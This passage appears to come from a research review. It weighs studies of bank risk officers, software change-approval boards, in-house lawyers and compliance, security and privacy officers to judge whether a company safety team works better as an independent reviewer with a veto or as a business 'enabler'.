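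Berg estimated the effect in two ways. A regression discontinuity, which compares loans just on either side of a threshold because they should otherwise be similar, gave a 66% reduction in the odds of default. A difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change among loans affected by the new rule with the change among other loans, gave a reduction of almost 60%. Berg's 2015 published version reports that default rates fell by more than 50%.

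Loan officers might have avoided review by adjusting an applicant's details until the rating improved. Berg could check this because the bank kept the figures they first entered. When Berg used those figures to determine which loans should have gone to a risk manager, the estimated reduction was 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, though the new estimate was less certain. Loan officers had some control over what reached the risk manager, but not enough to explain the result.

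The risk managers achieved this while approving about 80% of the applications they saw. If their refusals alone halved the default rate, the refused applications must have been three times as likely to default as the average application. For the group of loans in the table, that means a default rate of about 15% within two years. Berg uses the same figure to estimate roughly whether the refusals made financial sense. They very probably did, since the bank's margin on a loan was only about 1% a year.

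Loan officers may also have prepared applications better, or dropped the worst ones, because they knew a risk manager would review them. Berg compares the risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Berg argues that the Church rarely rejected a candidate because the official's presence was enough to make people behave. The trader in Landier and colleagues' model drops bad purchases for the same reason.

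Berg attributes the result to the difference in incentives. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which counts against the idea that risk managers just knew more. It was also no larger for the bank's existing customers, whom a loan officer might want to please. But besides being paid differently from loan officers, the risk managers had no contact with applicants and gave the application a second look. A second loan officer with a sales bonus might have caught some of the same problems.

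Separate review can also damage the information that reviewers receive. Berg cites Brown and colleagues (2013), who found that loan officers responded to internal risk controls by inflating the subjective part of their assessments. An enabler hopes to avoid this distortion by earning people's trust.

Most importantly for the question of enablers, Berg compared a reviewer who could refuse with no reviewer at all. Every risk manager in the study had the final say and a salary that did not depend on lending. A bank that gave its risk managers sales targets, or let a branch head overrule them, might get a much smaller effect. The risk managers in the study did have a large effect even though the bank had already softened their role a little, through an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications.

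### Rank and reporting lines in banks

A risk manager who can refuse an individual mortgage may have no say in whether the bank buys large amounts of risky securities. That decision depends more on senior risk officers. No experiment has randomly assigned how much power these officers have, so researchers have compared banks whose risk officers already differed in rank.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, did this for 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built an index from six facts:

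- whether the company had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole business
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid people
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for such committees

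In 1994, 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another. In 2009 fewer than half of these officers were among the five highest-paid people at their company.

Banks with a higher score in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better stock returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in the share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

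The relationship with tail risk is less clear before adjustment for other differences among the banks. Banks that scored above the median for their year had significantly lower tail risk, but the simple correlation between a bank's score and its tail risk the following year was statistically indistinguishable from zero. High-scoring banks tended to be larger and to trade more derivatives, so a simple comparison could hide part of any benefit from their risk officers. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences.

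A well-run bank might also choose both safer business and a stronger risk officer. In an invented example, 50 banks are cautious and 50 are aggressive. A cautious bank has a 10% chance of a severe loss and an aggressive bank has a 30% chance, whoever its risk officer is. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones appoint a strong risk officer, 14% of banks with strong officers will have severe losses, compared with 26% of the others, so the officers will seem to have nearly halved the risk even though they had no effect.

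The bias could also go in the opposite direction and make strong risk officers look less useful than they are. Banks that plan to take large risks have more need of a strong risk officer, so strong officers would be concentrated at riskier banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks behaved after Russia's 1998 financial crisis to see which explanation fitted better. The banks with the largest losses in 1998 had lower scores for their controls than other banks from 1999 to 2009, and their scores rose no faster. If banks matched their controls to their risks, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most. The results suggest that some banks had a lasting preference for risk and weak controls, which makes the first kind of bias a serious concern.

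Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any trait that never changes, and the relationship remained. A bank could still have become more cautious after a bad year, and both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer for that reason. They accept that this is hard to rule out, but after using further statistical methods to test it, they concluded that changes in appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

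Ellul and Yerramilli's (2012) main index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to, although in an appendix they checked their results with a version that included reporting to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the reporting line directly. They collected facts about the management of 372 American banks in 2006 and compared them with the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits over 2007 and 2008. They had data on the reporting line for only 85 banks, most of them large.

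Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better in the financial crisis than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. They argue that a chief executive who wants growth and a risk officer who wants to limit risk may have conflicting interests. Most of their other measures of risk management had no clear relationship with performance, so the officer's reporting line seems to have mattered more than whether the bank had the usual committees.

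This is the closest statistical evidence on the reporting line of a safety team, but it is not very strong. Aebi and colleagues tested many features of bank management, which makes it more likely that one would look important by chance. They say they had no valid way to adjust for unmeasured differences among the banks, and a bank that has its risk officer report directly to the board may be more careful in many other ways. They also measured returns and profits, so we can't tell from their results whether any risk officer blocked a deal.

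Reporting to a board helps only if the board wants to hear about risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse. They suggest that before the crisis, boards pushed managers to increase shareholders' wealth and so encouraged risks that later went wrong. A safety team could be fully independent of the product division and still answer to directors who want to launch the product quickly.

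Evidence from insurers is another reason not to rely on the job title. *Chief Risk Officers and Firm Value* (da Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2019) used data on listed American insurers from 2009 to 2017 and found that those with a chief risk officer were, if anything, worth less. Company value is a poor measure of safety, since a risk officer who prevents a profitable gamble may lower the share price for years before anyone sees the benefit. Aebi and colleagues make the same point about banks before 2007, when a strong officer might have held back returns while the market was rising.

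### Routine changes to software

Software teams provide evidence against separate reviewers. Companies often require a manager or a committee, usually called a change advisory board, to approve each change before it reaches users. The research group DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) has surveyed software workers for years about how their teams release changes and how often those changes fail.

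Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) describe the early surveys in their book *Accelerate*, which draws on more than 23,000 responses. Teams that needed approval from an outside body released changes less often and took longer both to release them and to recover from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams'. Teams that had colleagues check one another's work, or had no approval process, performed better overall. The authors conclude that outside approval is worse than having no approval process.

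DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2019) similarly found that respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. The researchers again found no sign that formal approval reduced the failure rate. They argue that it can make matters worse, because teams that must wait for approval save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

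These findings deserve weight because they come from many organisations and describe the job people usually mean when they complain about a "department of no". They also fit Aghion and Tirole's argument that a veto without information changes little. A committee that spends an hour on dozens of changes it did not write will mostly add delay, and it is less likely to spot a mistake than a colleague who knows the code.

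But the surveys have the same weakness as the studies of bank risk officers. A company with fragile software and a history of failures is more likely to set up an approval board, so poor performance may lead to approval boards as well as result from them. Nobody assigned the boards to companies at random, the way Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors. The respondents also reported on their own teams.

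The DORA result is also good evidence about ordinary software faults but very weak evidence about catastrophes, because a failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose that a team makes 1,000 changes in a year, 100 of them fail, and one of those failures is a disaster. A review board that prevents only the disaster will lower the failure rate from 10% to 9.9%. A survey would not detect that difference, though that one refusal might matter more than everything else the board did.

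Most software changes are also easy to reverse. A team that can restore the previous version in ten minutes can let users find some of the faults, and it gets frequent feedback about its mistakes. But a company cannot take back the internal parameters of an AI model once it has published them, and a bank cannot undo a 25-year mortgage because the borrower looks risky in the second year.

*Accelerate* also reports that teams requiring approval only for high-risk changes performed neither better nor worse than average, so a company could probably send ordinary changes through quickly and keep outside review for the high-risk ones. The bank in Berg's study did much the same with mortgages, sending about 11% of applications to a risk manager. But someone must decide which cases count as high-risk, and a product team that rates its own launch has a reason to rate it low. At Berg's bank, a computer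 made that decision using a fixed threshold.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the enabler label on its own. In Gujarat the auditors' pay, appointment and supervision all changed, and Berg's bank added a reviewer where there had been none. The bank studies compare rank and reporting lines. No experiment appears to have given internal auditors or controllers (who oversee a business unit's finances) the same powers and pay while telling only some of them to act as "business partners".

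A comparison of two teams within one credit-rating agency comes somewhat closer to the contrast between an enabler and a separate reviewer. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. The teams also had different jobs, so business orientation may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

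An experiment on the label would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give experienced reviewers the same product files, some describing seriously dangerous products, and the same right to refuse a launch. They would tell half the reviewers that their job was to help the business launch safely, and the other half that it was to decide whether the product may launch. They could then count how many dangerous products each group stopped. A longer version could let product teams choose how much to tell their reviewer, to test whether reviewers in the enabler role detect more dangers, as its supporters expect.

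For now, existing results give a rough idea of how much detection would have to improve. Moore and colleagues' auditors refused 79% of the accounts when they worked for an investor and 71% when they worked for the company. If the enabler role reduced refusals by the same proportion, a safety team would need to detect only about 11% more dangers to make up for it, for example 56% of them instead of 50%. Involving the team early in a project could plausibly achieve that.

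The Gujarat figures imply a much harder task. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported about 35% of violations, compared with 86% under the new system. If a safety team's reporting rate fell by the same proportion, the team would have to detect about two and a half times as many dangers to stop as many launches. That is impossible for a team that already detects more than about 41% of them. Neither calculation is a forecast, because the Gujarat figures combine failures to test with failures to report, and a company's employees are not factory auditors. But the difference between the two results suggests that a company risks far more by letting product teams control its reviewers' pay and appointment than by asking those reviewers to be helpful.

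## Field studies of bank risk and corporate compliance departments

The bank statistics cover risk officers' rank and reporting line, but not what happened when one of them objected to something profitable. Several researchers have studied this inside banks and companies. For *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) drew on 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005, and 53 more at five other banks between 2006 and 2010. She also attended a policy workshop at one bank and had an office in the risk department of another, where she could observe staff. The paper refers to all seven banks by invented names or letters.

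### A profitable division defeats its risk team

At Fraser Bank, risk officers put a number on every risk they could. They combined the numbers into "economic capital", an estimate of the most a division would lose in all but the worst cases. The bank came to charge each division for this capital when it measured profit and set pay, so a division with more measured risk looked less profitable.

In the mid-1990s, the team that calculated the bank's economic capital concluded that some divisions were taking more risk than their past results suggested, and it proposed a new way of dividing the capital. The fastest-growing division, which also earned the largest profit, called its new share unacceptably high. Its experts pointed out that the team's method was unlike anyone else's and accused the head of the team of a personal "vendetta". The dispute lasted two years and ended when the whole team,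 including its head, left the bank.

Some of the capital still had not been assigned to any division, and senior planners began to worry that investors would ask why. The bank then hired a new head of economic capital from the division that had won the dispute. He asked for a steering group that included the most powerful divisions, and the group chose a method about as sophisticated as the industry average. The method raised every division's share, but none radically. The group approved it unanimously in November 2002.

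Mikes regards the second team as successful because the bank came to use its figures in judging and paying managers. She also notes that the team may have assigned less capital to the fast-growing division than it wanted to. If so, it gained influence partly by giving way on the point that had started the dispute. The capital charge that Landier and colleagues consider as a remedy could fail in the same way if the division paying it is powerful enough to change it.

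### Warnings without a right to refuse

Goethebank's risk officers trusted their models less and relied more on discussion. The chief risk officer had only about 30 staff at headquarters but set the agenda for the executive board's monthly risk committee, and used it to raise questions such as whether the bank should expand at home or abroad. The insurance division's risk committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on numerical reports and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics that business managers presented. People who tell a risk department to become a partner hope for something close to this.

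Goethebank did not always act on what its risk staff found. During a crisis among European insurers in 2002, the economic capital team saw risk rising in the insurance division's share portfolio. The bank took corrective action only after the division's profits had suffered. The head of the team then proposed using economic capital to monitor performance, since the team had used it to detect the problem before it appeared in the accounts. The department that already monitored performance objected, and the chief risk officers did not back the proposal. The head of the team withdrew it and left the bank.

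Bank D's chief risk officer played devil's advocate at quarterly reviews by asking country managers why their business was growing so quickly. These questions carried more weight after the financial crisis, when capital was scarce. A colleague of the officer said that standards slip in good years, so that "what was a no-no two years ago suddenly becomes acceptable". The colleague added that risk managers find it hard to be the first to call a halt, because the heads of local businesses earn nothing for being cautious. Bouvard and Lee's model predicts a similar pattern.

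Bank E required its risk department to sign off on each deal. The bank specialised in loans of close to a billion dollars to fast-growing companies, and its managers understood that one bad loan could destroy it. The deputy chief risk officer told Mikes about refusing a loan to an American sugar company whose finances looked good. The company depended on government subsidies and failed when they ended. "People grumbled when I turned down the deal," the deputy said, and nobody offered congratulations afterward.

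This is Mikes's clearest account of a refusal that stood even though the deal looked profitable, but it comes only from the person who refused. The account is undated, and the borrower was American although the bank focused on emerging markets, so the refusal may have happened at one of that person's earlier employers.

Bank E's chief credit officer had the right to refuse deals and also held long meetings with the deal-makers who proposed them. The officer learned how each deal-maker worked and when enthusiasm might cloud their judgement, which helped the officer spot exaggerated proposals and know how to approach someone who needed slowing down. A reviewer can evidently be close to the business and still have the right to refuse, but Bank E's deal-makers had a strong reason to attend the meetings because they needed the officer's approval.

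### How one risk group became more influential than another

For *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Their summary for managers, *How experts gain influence*, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two banks' risk groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice people across Saxon relied on its group for important work, while few people at Anglo noticed theirs except on specialist risk questions.

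Hall and colleagues studied how risk managers built personal connections with decision makers, and how they adopted, used and reworked tools, which the researchers call "toolmaking". Mikes and colleagues count toolmaking as one of four skills, along with teamwork, "trailblazing" (finding new uses for one's expertise) and "translation" (making that expertise understandable to others). Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four skills, and Anglo's in only some. Anglo's group kept its place in the organisation but did not gain the wider role that Saxon's had won.

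CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes research on the risk chief of an unnamed British bank, who began as a "box-ticker" and gained influence over about a decade. First she distributed 10,000 booklets that presented her department's view of risk as one for the whole bank. Then she introduced new practices, including work with scenarios. Such tools can bring a department's thinking into decisions made without its staff present.

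Bank C in the 2011 study shows how quickly a useful tool can gain a risk officer access during a crisis. At nine every morning, its chief risk officer received a report on the nine positions most able to cause large losses that quarter. The figures skipped the bank's usual price checks, which took months, and the officer accepted that some might be wrong. The board valued having them in time, and by 2010 many people expected the officer to become chief executive. But a risk officer who hopes to run the bank has a reason not to upset its most profitable divisions.

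The Saxon and Anglo comparison is good evidence that teams with equal formal standing can have very different amounts of influence. But Hall and colleagues studied how experts compete for managers' attention, and a manager who pays attention may still go ahead. Reworking a tool so that managers will use it can also remove the parts they dislike, as Fraser's second team did with its capital charge. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, report seven more cases in which risk departments used "intrusive" discussions to bring risks into the open and help managers decide how to respond. Those discussions improve detection and advice, but managers can have them without giving anyone the right to block a decision.

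### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

In-house lawyers should find it easier than risk officers to refuse, because they can point to the law. Nelson and Nielsen (2000), in *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, interviewed 42 of them at 22 large American companies in the mid-1990s. They sorted the lawyers into three groups according to how they described their work:

- "Cops", 17% of the sample, gave only legal advice. They monitored compliance and were able to say no to a manager or go over the manager's head.
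- "Counsel", 50%, mixed legal advice with business and ethical advice. This group included everyone who did not clearly fit either of the others.
- "Entrepreneurs", 33%, advised on business decisions and promoted the legal department to colleagues as a source of value.

Only a third of the lawyers were randomly selected, and most held senior posts, so these proportions may not be typical of in-house lawyers.

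Lawyers who sounded strict did not always claim the most power. Nelson and Nielsen's example of a "cop" was the head of legal affairs at a chemical company, who also sat on its board. When a plan was illegal, he told managers so and warned that they might go to prison, but he added, "I can't forbid it." Their example of a "counsel" was the top lawyer at a bank, who said his job was to make the decision and ensure the business went along with it. He admitted sometimes deceiving colleagues to get his way.

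Rank seems to have mattered more than style. Of the 11 lawyers in their company's top management, 10 said they made the final decision on whether to accept a legal risk, compared with 35% of the others. Yet the top managers included the same proportions of cops, counsel and entrepreneurs as the whole sample. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with higher-ranking risk officers did better, though the evidence here comes from a small number of lawyers describing themselves. Nelson and Nielsen also had the impression that many legal risks never reached the senior lawyers who could have decided on them.

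Almost every lawyer could imagine going over a manager's head to stop a deal, but few could remember doing so. Several said their companies were very ethical, but some also described pressure not to refuse. In one company, a lawyer said, "it's a no-no to say no". Eighteen of the 42 said they promoted the law and lawyers to colleagues, and 13 of these admitted that this affected how they gave advice.

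In the interviews, lawyers who sat inside a business unit heard about questionable plans sooner and could stop them earlier. One lawyer in a central department had to "hunt down and chase and spy on" executives to learn what they were doing. But Nelson and Nielsen, citing earlier research by Robert Rosen, warn that embedded lawyers face more pressure to agree with their colleagues. One general counsel felt so strongly that lawyers should report to him rather than to the business that he might have resigned over it.

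These interviews are three decades old, and in-house lawyers have since become more powerful. *The In-House Counsel Movement*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes their prestige as still growing 25 years after Rosen wrote about it in 1989. Legal departments as large as big law firms can investigate more, and their heads may find it easier to refuse. But power within the legal profession does not always bring power over managers. Nelson and Nielsen found that in-house lawyers in the 1990s had already gained power relative to outside law firms but remained under similar pressure to please executives.

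### Managers who choose their lawyer

In 1993 Nelson and Nielsen spent ten days at a financial company they call Alphacorp and interviewed 34 people there. Because they spoke to managers as well as lawyers, they could learn how the business used its legal department. One manager chose a "hard-line" lawyer for a difficult negotiation and a softer one for a friendly contract renewal. Others preferred a lawyer called Attorney X in the study, whom they saw as more willing to challenge legal limits.

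One of these managers wanted a subsidiary that could chase customers more aggressively than Alphacorp's wholesome image allowed. He compared the effect he wanted to a collection agency run by the Mafia boss John Gotti. Earlier legal advice had suggested the arrangement was impossible, but Attorney X found a way to do it. The earlier advice was therefore set aside without anyone senior overriding it. Attorney X may have been right about the law, but the company's records would show only that the project had legal approval.

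Letting managers choose their reviewer can quickly weaken a veto. Suppose each lawyer would refuse a dangerous plan 80% of the time, independently of the others. A manager who can ask three lawyers then has a 49% chance of finding one who approves, compared with 20% if the company assigns one. Lawyers in the same department probably agree more often than independent judgements would, which would lower the 49% figure. But a manager who already knows which lawyer is most lenient needs to ask only once. The factories in Gujarat had the same advantage when they chose their own auditors.

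Refusing can also damage a lawyer's career. An entrepreneurial lawyer at another company said a senior colleague, Bill, had acted as the company's conscience and played devil's advocate. This had made Bill "quite unpopular", and the company never considered him for corporate secretary, although he was the natural choice. The lawyer was a rival who expected to rise above Bill, so the story may be unfair to him, but the lawyer clearly saw that being positive helped a career.

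Alphacorp also provides the best example of influence succeeding without a veto. An executive thought the company should tell another business that it was negotiating with a third party, but the president of the subsidiary refused. A lawyer then included the point in a memo about something else, without presenting it as a legal opinion. The company eventually disclosed the talks, although the lawyer had no right to overrule the president. But disclosure did not require the company to give up the deal, so the president had less reason to resist than if the lawyer had tried to block the deal.

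In another case, human resources staff did block a manager. He wanted to force out a disabled employee and had ordered colleagues to stop helping the man into and out of the building. One of the staff said they overruled the order and told the manager it was unacceptable. However, they were protecting one employee from one manager, and cancelling a large project would probably meet much more resistance.

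### Compliance officers and the struggle to be heard

Ethics and compliance officers usually have less law to cite than lawyers do, because part of their job concerns behaviour that is legal but wrong. Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, studied these officers using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the collected material without starting from a fixed hypothesis. They found that companies had hired most of the officers in response to outside doubts about the company's legitimacy. The officers then had to convince their colleagues that their work was legitimate.

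A company that hires an ethics and compliance officer mainly to reassure outsiders may benefit whether or not anyone takes the officer's advice. In the University of Kansas's *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), co-author Niki den Nieuwenboer says that some managers find ethical questions harder to discuss and "more easily ignored". Treviño and colleagues identify conditions that may help officers gain acceptance. But acceptance means that colleagues regard the work as proper and worth listening to, and an accepted officer may still lose an argument about a profitable product.

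More recent research suggests why these officers might hesitate to refuse. *Growth through ethical identity work*, by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, reports that coworkers see compliance officers as a threat because they impose ethical expectations, and that the officers feel threatened too. Officers have to manage this tension to succeed. Becoming a business partner is an obvious way to seem less threatening, but it makes each refusal a bigger break from what coworkers expect.

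### Whether influence replaces a veto

Bankers often describe influence as more important than the power to block. Eric Holmquist of the consulting firm Capco told Banking Dive that influencing decisions is the "ultimate challenge" for a chief risk officer. The trade publication Risk.net makes a similar case, citing a benchmarking study that found formal veto rights mostly at the largest lenders, which used them only as a last resort. But *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities* reports that in a survey taken after the financial crisis, more respondents than before said these officers could curtail a transaction on their own authority. The increase was 11% for compliance chiefs and 9% for risk chiefs.

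A bank's risk officers may owe their influence to a veto they rarely use. Deal-makers at Bank E presumably listened to the chief credit officer partly because the officer could refuse to sign. If the bank had kept the meetings but dropped the sign-off requirement, the deal-makers might have become less candid or stopped attending.

To test whether influence can replace a veto, researchers would need to compare what happens to profitable projects opposed by equally influential reviewers with and without the right to refuse. None of these studies did this. The closest evidence comes from Goethebank, and it counts against the idea that influence is enough. The bank's risk staff had regular access to the board, but the bank did not act on their warning about the insurance division until the losses arrived. This is weak evidence because it is one case at one bank, and a veto might not have helped,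 since the danger came from shares the division already held.

Neither Mikes nor Nelson and Nielsen report seeing a reviewer refuse a profitable project and the refusal hold. Newer work on business partners also relies heavily on what reviewers say about themselves. Mahony summarises a 2025 study of 31 chief risk officers in Britain that describes them as changing from enforcers into strategic partners. In Bayes Business School's *City firms see new look CROs as drivers of growth, research suggests*, the same researchers conclude that the most effective officers collaborate at board level, even if their role can sometimes require independent thinking. Showing that collaboration stops bad decisions would take evidence about particular decisions, not just interviews, which can show that risk officers value collaboration.

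### How far to trust what reviewers say

Even honest reviewers can misjudge their own influence. The deputy at Bank E remembered refusing a company that later failed. Refusing one that later prospered would have been less pleasant to remember, and the bank might never have learned of that company's success. Reviewers may also take credit for changes that managers would have made anyway.

Mikes treats much of what risk officers told her as "boundary-work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how experts describe their field to gain authority or avoid blame. After Bank B lost heavily in the financial crisis, its director of risk methods said that it had not been their job even to suggest the decisions that might have prevented the losses. A risk officer can therefore benefit from claiming much influence after a success and little after a failure.

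The choice of interviewees can also bias the findings. Nelson and Nielsen suggest that lawyers who act as cops must change or be left behind, and that their companies may eventually force them out. Interviews with the lawyers who remain would then miss some of those who refused most often. A better study would follow each proposal from first objection to final decision and interview the reviewer and the manager. It would also look for people who had left.

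Until someone does that, accounts are most believable when other evidence supports them or the speaker gains little from them. Managers at Alphacorp openly described choosing their lawyers, and a cop on his company's board said he could not forbid anything. Fraser's 2002 annual report supports the account of the dispute there, since it still showed 8% of the bank's economic capital belonging to no division. Most of these accounts describe limits on a reviewer's power, although that may be partly because an open defeat is easier to notice than a manager quietly taking good advice.

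## Field studies of security and privacy departments

Security and privacy departments deal with products more directly than most bank risk officers do, because a flaw in an app or in its handling of personal data is part of what the company is about to launch. In interviews with researchers, security chiefs have mostly described themselves as advisers with limited power. Researchers disagree about privacy officers. Some found officers with direct access to the chief executive and the board, while another found privacy departments that had come to share their companies' interest in collecting data.

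### How security chiefs describe their power

Ashenden and Sasse, in *CISOs and Organisational Culture* (2013), interviewed five security chiefs, from an oil company, a bank, an insurer, a media company and the British government. They used discourse analysis, which examines how people's choice of words portrays themselves and others. They chose organisations that followed recognised security standards, so these chiefs probably had better support than most.

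All five security chiefs presented themselves both as specialists who laid down rules and as colleagues who needed other people's cooperation, two roles that are hard to combine. One wanted employees to share responsibility for protecting the network, but drew them to security briefings with pizza and video games. Ashenden and Sasse argue that employees cannot tell whether such a chief regards them as equals or as children. A safety team that presents itself as an enabler but can block a launch has a similar problem, because a product team wants to know whether the safety team is there to help it or to judge it.

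One security chief feared that colleagues saw security as "an impediment to doing business". Ashenden and Sasse recommend that security chiefs let employees make more decisions, accept that some will be mistakes, and plan how to recover from them. This advice is reasonable for passwords and suspicious emails but much riskier for a launch that nobody can reverse.

Ashenden and Sasse also suggest that senior managers benefit from keeping security weak. Appointing a security chief satisfies regulators and moves responsibility to a specialist. Managers can then bypass security rules without asking the chief, on the grounds that their own business is more important, so nobody has to override the chief. But the interviews were about campaigns to make employees behave securely, not launches, and the researchers inferred the managers' motives without interviewing any managers.

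*Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 security chiefs and six senior leaders, including two chief executives and two finance chiefs, conducted between October 2019 and July 2020. Their 18 companies were based in Britain, and most were multinationals. Da Silva, who carried out the interviews, was a practising security chief and found many of the participants through professional contacts. This may have made them more open, but it also makes the sample less varied.

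Thirteen of the 15 chiefs called themselves "pragmatic" or used a similar word. Da Silva and Jensen think the chiefs were distancing themselves from an image of security as dogmatic. One worried about a reputation for bureaucracy and for "not being commercially minded". Several described explaining technical dangers to the board in plain language and in terms of money. Employers seem to want these skills. In *An exploration into the requirements and responsibilities of CISO roles*, Sadok and Reid found growing demand for soft skills in 50 British job advertisements from 2022 to 2025.

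The senior leaders largely accepted that they had to rely on their security chief's expertise. One finance chief said the security team recommended what it thought it needed to do "because it's quite specialised". This is real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. In a footnote, Da Silva and Jensen report that some companies expected the security chief to decide whether a risk was acceptable, which boards and executives normally decide.

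The same chiefs felt insecure in their jobs and expected to lose them after a serious breach, which is a reason to refuse a dangerous launch. But a chief can also suffer for bringing bad news, and one described a chief executive who became "very angry" when told about security risks. A written warning without a refusal offers some protection against both dangers, because it annoys executives less than a refusal and the chief can point to it after a breach. Insecure chiefs may therefore issue many warnings but rarely refuse a launch.

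Da Silva and Jensen recommend that companies treat the security chief like a weather forecaster, who advises on the level of risk instead of promising to keep the company secure. They add that a forecaster is less likely to lose the job over one wrong forecast. This might make security chiefs more candid, which would help detection. But a security chief who only advises cannot stop a launch, so somebody else would need both the authority to stop it and a reason to use that authority.

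### Much friction and little power

A weak security department can still get in people's way. *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough* (Hielscher, Menges and colleagues, 2023) is based on five workshops with 30 security leaders in Switzerland, most of them chief information security officers. The workshops took place between November 2021 and July 2022 and covered "human-centred security", which means designing security around how people work. To encourage frank discussion, the researchers made no recordings and relied on notes from more than 25 hours of talk. They had invited 92 people, and those who came were already interested in the subject.

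Even this group paid little attention to the burden security placed on employees. When the researchers asked how long employees spent each day on tasks such as logging in, the answers ranged from zero to 15 minutes, and most participants admitted they had never considered how much friction this caused. One said that an employee who did not accept spending this time was "not aware enough" and needed more training. Another wanted to forbid software developers from installing their own tools. The workshops suggest that a chief can want to enable the business, as all of Ruth and colleagues' interviewees did, and still know very little about how much security burdens employees.

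These security chiefs could impose rules on how employees logged in, but many could not get employees an hour off for training. Some ran voluntary events because middle managers would not set time aside. Several said that boards wanted to spend as little as possible on security and spent more only after a major incident. One failed to get employees' time by asking the boss for it, but succeeded by showing the results of fake phishing emails, which test whether employees click on a dangerous link. Hielscher and colleagues point out that the chiefs valued these tests mainly for producing numbers for the board, even though the researchers had shown them evidence that the tests did not improve employees' ability to spot real attacks.

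Hielscher and colleagues would prefer security chiefs to measure how much of employees' time they need and negotiate it with other departments, which would limit unreasonable demands. They do not conclude that chiefs need more authority over that time. This is a good argument for the enabler role in everyday security. The role may also help when chiefs have to refuse something, since colleagues who have put up with years of pointless rules are less likely to support a chief in an important dispute.

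Neither the bank interviews nor any of the three studies followed a product from a security chief's first objection to its launch, so they cannot show how often a refusal stands.

### Privacy officers with the ear of the chief executive

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies and found that few gave privacy any attention. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan returned to the subject in 2011 with *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, for which they interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders in the field. The study covered nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the gap*.

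Bamberger and Mulligan found that the privacy profession had changed a great deal, according to the summary in Waldman's *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Privacy officers treated the law as a minimum and tried to meet customers' expectations even where the law required less. The chief executive listened to the most successful officers, who reported directly to the board. Most officers said that senior executives in the business units had the main responsibility for privacy, and some companies placed trained privacy staff in those units, where they could spot problems early and influence the design.

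This is close to what supporters of the enabler role recommend, and the officers were probably more influential than the security chiefs in the other studies. But if a business executive is mainly responsible for privacy, the person who gains from the launch may also decide whether the privacy risk is acceptable.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended their research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. *The Modern Privacy Function* describes almost 100 interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other specialists. Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Daniel Solove in an interview that they had also spoken to engineers and others at the privacy officers' companies. Privacy officers had the most power in the United States and in Germany, where data protection officers also have a protected legal position. Companies in France and Spain tended towards compliance processes instead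 of building privacy into their work, according to the publisher's summary of the resulting book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015).

Privacy officers in both business and government warned of risks in bringing privacy into high-level discussions, according to IAPP's *Exploring high-level talks and risks for privacy officers* (2013), a notice from the privacy profession's main association. An officer who spends more time with executives may, for example, have less time to examine products. The shift toward a more strategic role has continued nonetheless. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's *The chief privacy officer's new priorities* (2025) describes a move "from risk manager to strategic partner" and reports that companies are turning away from narrow specialists.

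### Engineers who had not met them

The law professor Ari Waldman studied whether privacy officers' ideas reached the people who designed products. He interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. *Designing Without Privacy* draws on interviews with about 40 technologists and lawyers in the American technology sector. The lawyers worked for outside firms that wrote privacy notices for companies.

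Few of the engineers remembered meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work. Many thought privacy meant encryption, or telling users what data the company collected, and many thought it was not part of their job. Waldman connects these views with products such as the first version of the game Pokémon Go, which gained full access to the Google accounts players used to sign in. Its developers said this was a mistake. If so, a privacy specialist on the design team might have noticed it.

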